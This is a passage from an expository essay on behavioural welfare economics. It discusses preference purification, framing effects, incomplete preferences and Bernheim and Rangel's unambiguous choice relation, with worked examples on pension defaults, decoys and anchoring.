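Infante and colleagues describe a medical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A physician must decide for an unconscious patient who earlier answered survey questions about risky treatments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she said she would only just accept an operation for her chronic illness if it cured 90 percent of patients and killed the rest. Her other answers suggest that she treats a 90 percent chance as if it were 70 percent, and an 80 percent chance as if it were 60. Living with the illness is therefore worth 0.7 to her, on a scale where a cure is worth 1 and death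 0. The only operation available cures 80 percent, so she would value it at 0.6 and refuse it. The physician, who counts the 80 percent chance as 80 percent, values it at 0.8 and operates.

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) gives a general version of the method. The observer sees several rankings that a person displays in different circumstances, and looks for an underlying ranking that could have produced them all through a given process of distortion. *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) defends relying on a model of the process, because the same choices can have different implications for welfare depending on how the person made them.

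Even the right model of how people make mistakes may not let us fully infer their preferences from their choices. Suppose a diner looks along the counter and takes the first dish that is good enough. Cake and fruit are both good enough for her, but soup is not. She takes whichever of cake and fruit comes first, and soup only when there is neither. We can infer that she ranks soup last, but she would behave the same way whether she preferred cake to fruit or fruit to cake. The cafeteria director could therefore know exactly how her customers make mistakes and still not know which of the two to put first. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, prove that for a class of models including this one, choices can never show that one frame serves the person better than another.

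### The inner rational agent

Benkert and Netzer's limit concerns what an observer can learn about a latent preference, but Infante and colleagues doubt that people generally have one. They argue that preference purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons, or why its reasoning should produce a complete ranking that no frame can affect.

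"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is an imagined version of Joe with the same feelings but none of his limitations. He knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he has perfect self-control. But these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner will still feel drawn to whichever dish is in front, and it is hard to say what rule of reasoning he would break by taking it. He could make up a ranking, but that would hardly show that Joe already had it.

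Infante and colleagues have a similar complaint about the medical method. A patient who treats an 80 percent chance as if it were 60 percent doesn't believe it is 60, and she would say 80 if asked what the surgeon had told her. Expected utility theory approximates people's choices fairly well but doesn't describe how they reach them, so departing from it is not evidence of a reasoning error. Infante and colleagues would let the physician use the method to make inconsistent answers consistent, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

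Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends talk of purified preferences against these criticisms. In his version of the example, Joe worries about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these facts that Joe really prefers fruit, without supposing that a second, wiser Joe is reasoning inside him.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply that Joe's regret depends on context too. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he wishes he had taken the fruit. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for the cake, he might have regretted missing it. He values his health, but also small pleasures and spontaneity. Asking him which mood represents his true self won't help, because his answer may depend on the mood he is in.

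Hausman is right that we can talk about what people would prefer without assuming that they have a rational agent inside them. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and someone who picked lottery C can prefer D in the sense that they would take D once they saw how the two compare. We could even define a latent preference as the ranking a person would have after the smallest change that made their attitudes consistent. This definition needs no inner agent, but it doesn't always give one answer. Savage, for example, could have restored consistency by changing either of his two choices. A narrower version of Infante and colleagues' objection therefore still holds. A person has a latent preference when correcting the error leads to one answer, but we can't assume that it always will.

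Hausman later moved closer to this position in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), which contrasts two people. Gertrude, in *Hamlet*, drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want to die, so correcting her belief is enough to show that her choice was a mistake. Mary, who is nearly diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party, knowing exactly what is in it, and regrets it the next morning. Hausman thinks economists who claim to find Mary's true preference would often be inventing one. He says much the same about pensions. Many employees have no preference until they see the form, so they could be better off by their own standards under either default.

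He still favours enrolling them automatically, because saving for retirement is good for most people. That is a sensible argument for the June form, but it relies on general knowledge about what is good for people, not on anything we can infer from the new starter's choices. To show that the starter made a mistake in January, we would need something like Gertrude's poison or the merged marbles. For example, the starter might have overlooked the employer's contribution and would have joined at once on hearing about it. A starter who understood the plan perfectly and still accepted the form's default is more like Joe at the counter. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists might respect such a person's choices without looking for preferences behind them. Sugden has developed this idea into a theory.

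## The case that context changes what people have reason to choose

Savage corrected himself because he could find no relevant difference between his two choices. Other reversals do involve a relevant difference, which observers miss if they record only the options and the choice. An action may be rude in one context but not in another. The context may also be evidence about what the options are like, or it may remind the person of different reasons for choosing. Each of these can excuse a reversal, but their implications for welfare differ.

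### The last apple

A dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She wants it, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. The economist Amartya Sen uses this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue against the idea that choices can be inconsistent in themselves.

If we record only what the guest ends up with, she chooses nothing rather than an apple from the smaller menu, and an apple rather than nothing from the larger one. These choices violate the weak axiom in the same way as the tenant's switch to flat A when flat D appears. But nobody who knew the rule about the last apple would think the guest was confused.

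Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether any set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. The guest's choices conflict if she cares only about eating apples, but they are consistent if she wants fruit only when she can take it politely. Conversely, a guest who takes an apple from each basket satisfies the weak axiom, but if she was trying to be polite, taking one from the first basket was a mistake.

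An evaluator can still learn from the guest's choices by describing her options more fully. She ranks taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third. In the formula u + V, V is the embarrassment of taking the last apple, which really makes her worse off. A host who wants her to have some fruit should therefore put out more apples rather than press the last one on her. Philosophers such as John Broome have tried to say how finely to divide options in general, but in this case the rule of manners is enough to divide them.

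The example shows that a reversal need not be a mistake, but it doesn't show that most reversals are like the guest's. We can excuse her because we know she is following a rule of politeness. As far as anyone knows, no such rule explains why adding flat D to the list would change whether someone rents flat B.

### What the wording reveals

In an older example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. The usual explanation is that a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook a steak well. The diner's choices follow the same pattern as the guest's, but he wants a good meal in both cases, and the longer menu changes only what he believes about the steak.

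Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that wording can change beliefs. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other, as with "80 percent of patients survive" and "20 percent of patients die". But a patient who hears one of them also learns which one the doctor chose. If doctors tend to mention deaths when a treatment kills more patients than usual, that choice is evidence about the treatment. Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They argue that rationality requires the same response to both descriptions only when this condition is met.

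They tested whether speakers choose their words in this way by having people roll a die six times and describe the result. Each person's die had either five white sides and one black or five black sides and one white. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour could come up often. When each colour came up three times, 83 percent of people reported how many rolls were black if black was the rarer colour on their die, but only 36 percent did if it was the more common one. Speakers apparently mention the outcome that happened more often than they expected.

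Suppose a listener who hasn't seen the die thinks black is equally likely to be the rarer or the more common colour. Using the figures from the experiment, hearing "black three times out of six" should raise the probability that black is the rarer colour from 50 percent to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent. Hearing "white three times out of six" should lower it to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 percent. In general, if C is some fact about the situation and a speaker must say either "A" or "B", then

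P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

If a speaker is more likely to say "A" when C is true, a listener should think C more likely after hearing "A" than after hearing "B". If C matters to the decision, the two wordings can reasonably lead to different choices.

Listeners do seem to draw these inferences. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then hand over "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full.

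*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Leong and colleagues that links such inferences to framing effects. People in one group rated a basketball player as more valuable if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who had read "made" guessed lower. A third group read both figures for the player, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They rated him more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made". So the inference was enough to reproduce the effect, though nobody in the third group saw a one-sided description.

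In a second experiment, the wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew how well a typical player shoots. The wording of a medical question affected them as much as anyone else. This makes the lung cancer survey harder to explain. Experienced physicians should have a fair idea of the usual survival rates, but the switch from survival to deaths affected them as much as patients.

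The disease problem is also difficult for this account. The same wording applies to both programmes, so describing outcomes as lives saved would have to give people a reason to prefer the safe programme to the gamble. In a preliminary test, Sher and McKenzie described both programmes in full, asked people which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. The safe programme was described by the number of people saved by 81 percent of those who preferred it and 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups tended to describe the gamble by both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem doesn't do. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that information conveyed by the wording explains the effect here.

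Another suggestion is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case programme A really is better than programme C. Mandel and Kapler (2018) report in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* that in an earlier experiment by Mandel, people who read the number this way showed the framing effect, unlike those who took it as exact. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where it would be odd to read a sure gain as a minimum.

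When context changes a choice by giving people relevant information, the choice can be reasonable without their tastes depending on context. A patient who accepts a treatment after hearing how many people survive it, but refuses it after hearing how many die, may want the same thing both times. The same may be true of an employee who reads a default as advice or a shopper who reads a decoy as a sign of what the market offers. An evaluator has to know what these people believed to find out what they want.

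The beliefs people form from the wording may also be false. Experimenters usually assign the wording at random, so it isn't evidence of anything, but participants don't know that. Reasonable inferences can mislead people outside the laboratory too. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave people a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. In one version girls did "just as well as" boys, and in the other boys did just as well as girls. Among readers who did not mention these sentences as an influence, 77 percent of those given the first version said boys were naturally better at maths, compared with 35 percent of those given the second. The effect was stronger in people who were better at working out what such sentences imply.

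A patient misled this way is in a position similar to Gertrude's with her wine. The remedy is to tell the patient the usual survival rate, which should make the doctor's choice of words matter less.

Decision theorists have also built formal models in which people may respond differently to logically equivalent frames if the choice of frame conveys relevant information. They did this first within Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, then in theories that drop expected utility. In *Framing*, Grüne-Yanoff (2016) notes that extensions of Jeffrey's theory typically lack a test for telling justified reversals from unjustified ones. He thinks Sher and McKenzie's definition works for particular experiments but doesn't specify in general when a listener may draw conclusions from a speaker's words.

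### Different frames, different reasons

A frame can also affect a decision without telling the person anything new, by drawing attention to a reason they already had. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List model this by treating each option as a bundle of properties. A person ranks the options using only the properties that motivate them at that moment. Suppose Joe always cares more about his health than about taste. If the cafeteria display makes him think only of taste, he takes the cake, and if it makes him think of both, he takes the fruit.

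In their model, context can matter in two ways. The dinner guest cares about a feature of the context, whether the apple is the last one, and she cares about it whichever basket she sees. Joe's context changes which properties he cares about. We could say that his preference differs between the two displays, which would make it a context-dependent taste. But the model leaves open whether it is good for Joe to forget about his health.

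The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Rational Framing Effects* that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under different frames, even when we know it is the same. His main example is Aeschylus's Agamemnon, who can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

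Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical". They would be cyclical if Agamemnon were ranking bare outcomes, but Bermúdez thinks people rank outcomes under some description. In a complicated decision, a rational person should be open to all the relevant reasons, and some reasons are hard to see outside a particular frame. Someone who looks at the decision in several ways may therefore end up with quasi-cyclical preferences, and Bermúdez thinks these are as rational as the process that led to them.

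This seems a better argument for considering several frames than for following whichever one comes first. Agamemnon has to kill his daughter or spare her, however he describes the choice. If he would kill her when a priest spoke of the goddess's will, but spare her when the priest spoke of murder, neither decision would seem to take all his reasons into account.

Bermúdez also gives a more ordinary example, in which reframing helps someone resist temptation. A woman at a party prefers another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefers "having resisted the drink" to the drink. The second description gives her an extra reason to stop, because she might be proud of resisting or take it as a sign that she will resist next time.

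However, a frame can help without supplying a reason. Bermúdez cites an experiment in which children could have one treat at once or wait for a larger reward. Those told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think about how the treats taste waited 5. Thinking about a marshmallow's resemblance to a cloud may make waiting easier, but the resemblance is no reason to wait for the larger reward.

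Bermúdez doesn't extend his defence to the classic experiments. He thinks people in them usually fail to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, and change their minds when someone points it out. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that the defence may cover many of those experiments.

### Choosing without a ranking

Many psychologists think people construct their preferences when they have to choose, rather than looking up a ranking they already have. Some of the early evidence came from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose participants tended to choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. This pattern is easier to explain if choosing and pricing prompt different ways of working out an answer than if both answers come from one stored ranking.

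McKenzie and colleagues argue that such reversals need not be irrational, because rationality doesn't require a complete ranking. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie attribute the gaps in people's rankings to conflicting or imprecise values. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, faced a conflict of values when he had to choose between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother.

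Suppose the tenant thinks each minute off the walk to work is worth somewhere between $8 and $12 a month, and can't be more exact. Flat A is 20 minutes closer than flat B, so the shorter walk is worth between $160 and $240 a month, and A's rent is $200 higher. The tenant's values don't rank A against B. Taking $10 off B's rent wouldn't change this, since the new difference of $210 is still within the range. If flat D then leads the tenant to take A, neither choice is a mistake, because neither flat was better.

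However, D broke a deadlock without giving the tenant any reason to prefer A, so this does not mean that the tenant has a taste for A when D is on the list. V then neither adds to the tenant's welfare nor causes a mistake, a possibility that the two readings of the formula did not allow for. The agent can list D or leave it out without making the tenant worse off. If D had instead reminded the tenant how much they hate walking in the rain, the preference for A might be genuine.

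### A number drawn from a bowl

The wine buyer's numbered ticket is a good test of these arguments. The number is obviously random, so it can't be advice from the merchant or evidence about the wine. Nobody will think her rude for ignoring it, and an 80 on a ticket doesn't remind her of any reason to want the bottle. The defence based on imprecise values is the only one so far that applies.

If any price from $10 to $35 is acceptable to her, then a limit of $30 and a limit of $15 are equally permissible, and she may use the ticket to choose between them. But she can lose money if she does this more than once. Suppose she draws 80 and buys the bottle for $28. A week later she draws 12, decides that the bottle is worth only $15 to her, and sells it back for $16, which leaves her with no wine and $12 less than she started with.

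In *Choices without preferences*, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) offer a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences that covers this kind of case. The habit Ariely and colleagues described, of keeping later answers consistent with an arbitrary first figure, protects the buyer from losing money to the merchant. In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) describes a similar safeguard, in which people with incomplete preferences can avoid harm by keeping what they have unless offered a clear improvement. Under this rule, the buyer would keep the bottle unless someone offered more than $35.

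The defence works only if the number she draws moves her price only within her range. If drawing 99 led her to pay $50, she would have paid more than the bottle could be worth to her. To rule this out we need to know her range. The obvious way to find it is to ask her questions, but the tickets can affect her answers.

### Do people disown their choices?

Tversky and Kahneman based their case partly on the claim that people want to be consistent once they see their conflicting answers. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the evidence for this claim was anecdotal. Deborah Frisch collected figures in 1993 and found that between 47 and 69 percent of the people who had reversed their choice in the disease problem said afterwards that they should treat the two versions alike, while the rest saw no error.

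In one of McKenzie and colleagues' further experiments, people rated how lean some minced beef was when the label said "85% lean" and again when it said "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. When the researchers showed the two labels side by side and explained that nothing else differed, only 15 percent of participants changed an answer. Participants also rated how reasonable it is to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale. Those who had done so averaged 6.4, just above the midpoint, and the others averaged 3.3. Only 2 percent changed their ratings after reading arguments for and against consistency.

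A version of the disease problem gave similar results. About 20 percent of people switched between the two wordings, and on average they thought this fairly reasonable. Again, the arguments persuaded hardly anyone. These figures exclude almost half of the participants, who failed a comprehension question about the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues also mention that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results using another method. So it would be wrong to assume that nearly everyone disowns a reversal, or that nearly everyone stands by it.

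Evidence about careful thought doesn't settle the matter either. Mandel and Kapler describe a study in which the framing effect disappeared when people had to justify their choice in writing. But in their own two experiments, with 190 and 316 people, none of the measures of reflectiveness predicted who would follow the frame.

A person who disowns one of their choices has strong grounds for calling it a mistake if they misread the question or overlooked something. In other cases, they may have formed a ranking only when they saw both versions together, as SuperReasoner could, in which case the choice they now reject was permissible when they made it.

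None of this shows that people had reason to choose lottery C over lottery D. Merging the marbles gave them no evidence that C was better, and imprecise values don't justify the choice either, because D is at least as good however much someone values each prize. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the rule against choosing a dominated option holds even when preferences are incomplete or frames differ in how informative they are. They also accept that two choices that are harmless separately can be costly in combination, as when people took a sure gain and a risky loss. But they doubt that people often face choices constructed this carefully outside the laboratory.

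Some reversals are mistakes, some reflect a real difference in what the person wants or believes, and some occur because the person had no preference to begin with. An evaluator who can't tell these cases apart might set the conflicting choices aside and rely on the rest, as Bernheim and Rangel propose.

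## The case for counting only unambiguous choices

A firm can learn something from its staff's choices without explaining why half of them choose whichever option is the default on the pension form. Suppose nobody avoids an option because it is the default. Then 30 in every hundred would take the plan on either form, 20 would take the pay on either form, and 50 would switch with the default. The firm can conclude that the plan is better for the 30 and the pay for the 20, but it doesn't know which is better for the other 50.

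Bernheim and Rangel turn this idea into a general theory. Because a person's choices can conflict, some economists, including Sugden, have concluded that choice is the wrong basis for judging welfare. Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the basis but drop the search for a latent preference behind it. Bernheim adds that people might accept this approach for different reasons, for example because they think governments govern better when they defer to people's choices.

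### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu and d is the frame. They suggest separating the two by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. The evaluator then picks a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations to use as guidance. It can include all or only some of the situations the person might face.

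The unambiguous choice relation, P*, compares options using only the choices in this domain:

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

The person doesn't have to choose x every time, because a third option may be better than both. If all choices in the domain are consistent, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, P* ranks neither above the other.

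This covers decoys as well as frames. The tenant chose flat B from {A, B} and flat A from {A, B, D}. P* doesn't rank A and B, because the tenant chose each one once when the other was available. But if the tenant never chooses D when A is available, then A P* D. The agent can tell from these choices that D would be worse for the tenant than A, but not whether A or B would be better.

An option counts as optimal on a menu if P* ranks nothing on that menu above it. Anything the person chooses within the domain is therefore optimal on the menu it came from, and other options may be too. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when it has thirty. Leaving with nothing might be best for him, since he does that when he sees all thirty, or strawberry might be best, since he prefers it to everything else when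 the decision is less overwhelming. Both count as optimal on the long menu, although he never picks strawberry from it.

### Why P* has no cycles

Suppose a café customer, offered two drinks at a time, chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. If we went by these choices alone, every drink would be worse than some other drink, and we couldn't recommend any of them.

P* avoids this because it also uses her choice from all three. Suppose P* ranked tea above coffee, coffee above water and water above tea. Offered all three, she couldn't choose coffee because tea is there, water because coffee is there, or tea because water is there. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something, so P* can't contain this cycle. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

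If she takes tea from the three, then tea P* coffee and coffee P* water. Tea and water are unranked, because she took water from the pair but tea from the three. P* is therefore not always transitive, but because it has no cycles, every finite menu has an optimal option, and an adviser who moves her through a series of improvements can never bring her back to where she started.

The proof requires the domain to include every finite menu in at least one frame. If the evaluator leaves out the menu with all three drinks, the cycle returns.

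Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice. To overrule a choice is to judge that the person could have done better from the same menu. A criterion that ranked nothing would never overrule a choice, but it would be useless. Suppose another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. Then the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available. The other criterion implies that x would have been better, so it overrules that choice. An evaluator who wants to rank more pairs than P* does must therefore reject at least one choice in the domain.

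### Anchors and the selves they bring out

When a person chooses differently in different frames, some economists treat that person as several "selves." They can then call an outcome a Pareto improvement if every self is better off with it, as they would for a group of people.

Bernheim and Rangel show that P* gives the same answers as this test under two conditions. Every menu must be able to appear in every frame, and within each frame the person must choose as if maximizing a utility function. These conditions don't require her to have several selves in any literal sense. If x has higher utility than y in every frame, she never takes y when she could have x, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, she never takes y from the menu {x, y} in any frame, so x has higher utility in every frame.

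Anchors of the kind that Ariely and colleagues studied meet both conditions. Suppose the wine buyer has $100 to divide between wine, z, and everything else, y. She maximizes

ln y + d ln z, where y + z = 100.

The number d is between 0.5 and 1, depending on which ticket she has just drawn. (Bernheim and Rangel use a more general formula.) She divides her money so that the last dollar spent on wine adds as much as the last dollar spent on other things, which means d/z = 1/y. She therefore spends 100d/(1 + d) on wine, which is $33.30 when d is 0.5 and $50 when d is 1.

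To see how P* ranks different amounts, we can calculate their utility under the lowest and highest anchors:

| Spent on wine | Utility when d = 0.5 | Utility when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5.88 | 7.38 |
| $33.30 | 5.95 | 7.71 |
| $40 | 5.94 | 7.78 |
| $50 | 5.87 | 7.82 |
| $60 | 5.74 | 7.78 |

Spending $50 is better than spending $60 in both columns, so P* ranks it higher. Spending $33.30 is better than spending $20 in both columns too. But $40 beats $50 under the low anchor and loses to it under the high one, so P* leaves them unranked. (The two extremes are enough to check, because the difference in utility between any two amounts changes in a straight line as d rises.)

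Each amount from $33.30 to $50 is the buyer's choice under some anchor, so all of these amounts, and only these, are optimal. A wine club that made her spend $60 would be worse for her than one that made her spend $50. P* does not rank a club that charged $40 against one that charged $50.

The range narrows as the anchor's influence weakens. If d varied only between 0.7 and 0.75, the optimal amounts would run from about $41.20 to $42.90. Bernheim and Rangel prove in general that P* approaches the standard ranking as people's choices approach consistency. Economists had long assumed that they could ignore small inconsistencies, but they could not check this without a criterion that also covers inconsistent choices.

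### Narrowing the welfare-relevant domain

If P* ranks too few options, the evaluator can look for choices to exclude. Excluding one may resolve a conflict, and it never undoes a ranking already in P*. Bernheim and Rangel consider several grounds for excluding choices.

Bernheim and Rangel are most confident about excluding choices in which the person misperceived the menu. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn the room was dark, we should go by the choice of x. Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to London who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. We don't need to decide whether these pedestrians like danger, because they didn't know a car was coming.

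An evaluator can use memory tests, medical examinations or brain scans to identify such cases. This evidence helps the evaluator decide which of a person's choices to count, but it doesn't replace those choices. When nearly all of a person's choices may be suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would consider using the choices of otherwise similar people instead.

Another ground is coherence. If most of a person's choices fit a pattern, perhaps we should ignore the few that do not. Any choice is coherent by itself, though, so we need to say how large a pattern must be. Bernheim and Rangel have no general answer, but they think the idea works for present bias.

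A woman counts everything after today at 95 percent of its value but otherwise doesn't mind waiting. She can have a reward worth 100 in 30 days. If she has to make a final decision today, she gives it up only for something worth more than 95 now.

But suppose she can decide day by day, with a smaller reward on offer each day. On day 29 she would take about 95 rather than wait for 100. On day 28 she foresees this, so she would accept about 90. By the same reasoning, she would accept about 21 today. She therefore sometimes takes 22 today when waiting would have got her 100, so P* leaves the two unranked. With a year to wait, the amount she would accept today is practically nothing, and Bernheim and Rangel admit that P* may be of little use for decisions as distant as retirement.

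The decision made once and for all reflects her view at one moment, while the daily decisions mix her views on 30 different days. If the evaluator excludes the daily decisions for this reason, P* ranks 100 in 30 days above anything worth less than 95 today. This gives her view on the first day special status, since that is the only day she can still choose today's reward.

An evaluator might also prioritize simple choices, since people probably understand them better. The simplest menus have two options, but choices from pairs alone can form a cycle, as the café customer's do.

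Finally, we might follow whatever the person usually does, but it is hard to decide how to count. A firm could print a hundred slightly different opt-out forms and one opt-in form, and the extra forms shouldn't make the plan better for anyone. We could instead count how often people meet each situation, but they may think most clearly in a rare one. Someone might understand a pension plan only when a patient colleague explains it, which might happen once.

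Misperception seems the best of these grounds for excluding a choice, because we can often establish it without first deciding which option is better for the person. The other three give us less reason to think anything was wrong with the choices we exclude.

### Choices between choices

Letting people settle their own conflicts may seem fairer. The firm could ask the new starter which of the two forms to use and ignore what they do on the other. Bernheim and Rangel call this choice between choices a meta-choice.

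A meta-choice adds one more choice to the domain, but the two earlier choices still conflict, so P* can't rank the plan and the pay. To resolve the conflict, the firm would have to discard the choice made on the rejected form, and it would need a reason to trust the starter's choice of form more than that earlier choice. If the reason is that the starter would also choose to be guided by the choice of form, the firm is relying on a third level of choice, which needs support from a fourth. The series has no natural end, and the answers at different levels may keep conflicting.

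Present bias shows why the higher level isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Someone may plan on Monday to eat salad on Tuesday, then order chips on Tuesday. If we ask her in advance which decision should count, we are asking when she isn't hungry. She will probably side with Monday's plan, but relying on that answer assumes that people judge better in advance, which is what we wanted to find out.

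Guilt creates the difficulty that Kőszegi and Rabin found in choices between menus. In Bernheim's version, a man who divides a prize equally out of guilt might be happier if someone else gave him everything, but guilt could also stop him from asking for it.

### Bernheim's revision

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, keeps P* but justifies it differently. He now starts from the principle that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, as long as we understand what we are choosing. This doesn't commit him to latent preferences, since he thinks people usually form an overall judgement only when they need one.

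Bernheim relies on choices rather than survey answers about happiness, even though people may form a judgement in both cases. He argues that choosing and policymaking have the same purpose, which is to select something that will benefit the person. Answering a survey has a different purpose, and the answer depends on what the person takes the words to mean. A guest at a party may say that wine would make her happier than soda, then take the soda because she has to drive home. Bernheim would go by her choice, though he thinks survey answers can help predict what people would choose when nobody can observe their choices.

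The evaluator first decides which choices deserve deference, then applies P* to them. In the earlier paper, misperception was one of several possible grounds for excluding choices. It is now central to the definition of a mistake.

Suppose a woman can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box and takes it. Bernheim calls this "characterization failure", because her picture of the options doesn't fit the information she had. The failure makes her choice a mistake if she would have taken the red box after another look, but she might like pears better than apples anyway. We can find out without knowing her preferences beforehand, by asking her what is in the boxes and then letting her look and choose again.

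Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used this approach to test a course in financial education. They asked people to value pairs of investments that paid the same amount but were described differently. For example, $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days comes to about $24, so it is worth the same as $24 promised in 15 days. If someone would pay $15 for the promise but only $11 for the growing investment, the description has affected their choice. If they also fail a test on compound interest, there is good reason to exclude the $11 and keep the $15. The $4 gap is the most they could lose by misjudging the investment. The course improved people's knowledge of compound interest, but on the whole it did not improve their decisions. People responded to its motivational message whether or not it suited their case.

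Bernheim's standard is stricter than the one many economists use. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated purchases made without such tags as mistakes. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim objects that the new tags may have changed how much weight shoppers gave to the money, in which case neither choice has to be a mistake. Before excluding the purchases made with ordinary tags, he would want evidence that shoppers forgot about the tax.

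Once the evaluator has settled the domain, Bernheim argues that P* is the only acceptable ranking. He asks for three things:

- The ranking has no cycles.
- If the person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
- If the person chooses x from a menu, nothing else on that menu ranks above x.

The ranking must include everything in P* to meet the second requirement, and it can't include anything more without violating the third, because any further ranking would put some option above one that the person chose instead. P* has no cycles, so it meets all three. An opponent would question the third requirement, but Bernheim can reply that anyone who thinks a choice was mistaken should have excluded it in the first step.

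### Does P* rank too little?

Naik and Reck say that P* gives no guidance on a wide range of policy problems, and compare this to the difficulty of finding policies that make everyone better off. Benkert and Netzer had raised the same concern about nudges.

The problem is worst when a policy changes only the frame. Suppose the firm switches from the January form to the June form, and a starter switches from choosing the pay to choosing the plan. The menu is the same on both forms, so the starter chose each option when the other was available. If both choices are in the domain, P* can't rank the plan above the pay. The same is true for everyone whose choice a nudge changes, so an evaluator can't use P* to show that the nudge helped them without excluding some of their choices.

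Bernheim replies that partial answers can still be useful. Suppose a man has two football tickets, and the lowest price at which he would sell them varies with the frame from $50 to $60. Using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. A scheme to give him tickets like these would be worthwhile if it cost $40 and wasteful at $70. The answer would be unclear only if the cost fell between $50 and $60.

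If we need a firmer answer, Bernheim would go back to the first step and look for evidence that people misunderstood some of their choices. He describes a man who knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would persuade him to save 10 percent of his income, but they wouldn't teach him anything. If an impartial adviser explained the consequences until the man understood them, he would choose to save 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. We can exclude the choices he made without understanding and use the ones he made with the adviser. P* then ranks 10 percent above nothing, so the advertisements help him, though advice would help him more.

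The conflict also sometimes matters less than we might expect, as Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found with pension defaults. Employees seem to act as if leaving the default were very costly, and whether this cost counts depends on which choices we use to judge welfare. But only employees who leave the default bear the cost, and for them it tends to be small.

These replies work when we can find a misunderstanding or when the range of possible answers is narrow. They don't help the firm with a starter who understands both forms and still follows the default. Bernheim says that in such cases the gaps in P* reflect the limits of our knowledge, and that admitting them is more honest. But if people form their judgements as they choose, there may be nothing more to know about whether this starter is better off in the plan. The firm would then need some other basis for choosing a form, such as the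 weights that Naik and Reck give to different frames.

### Overlooked options

P* can also be wrong when a person's choices are unambiguous. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket and takes her favourite product there. We can call the four products, from her most to least preferred, tea, crackers, soup and cereal. An observer doesn't know this ranking.

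Each aisle holds two products, and the shop fills the first aisle before using the second. The cracker and cereal boxes are too big to share an aisle. Cereal and soup go in the first aisle whenever the shop has them, while tea goes there only if there is room after everything else is in place.

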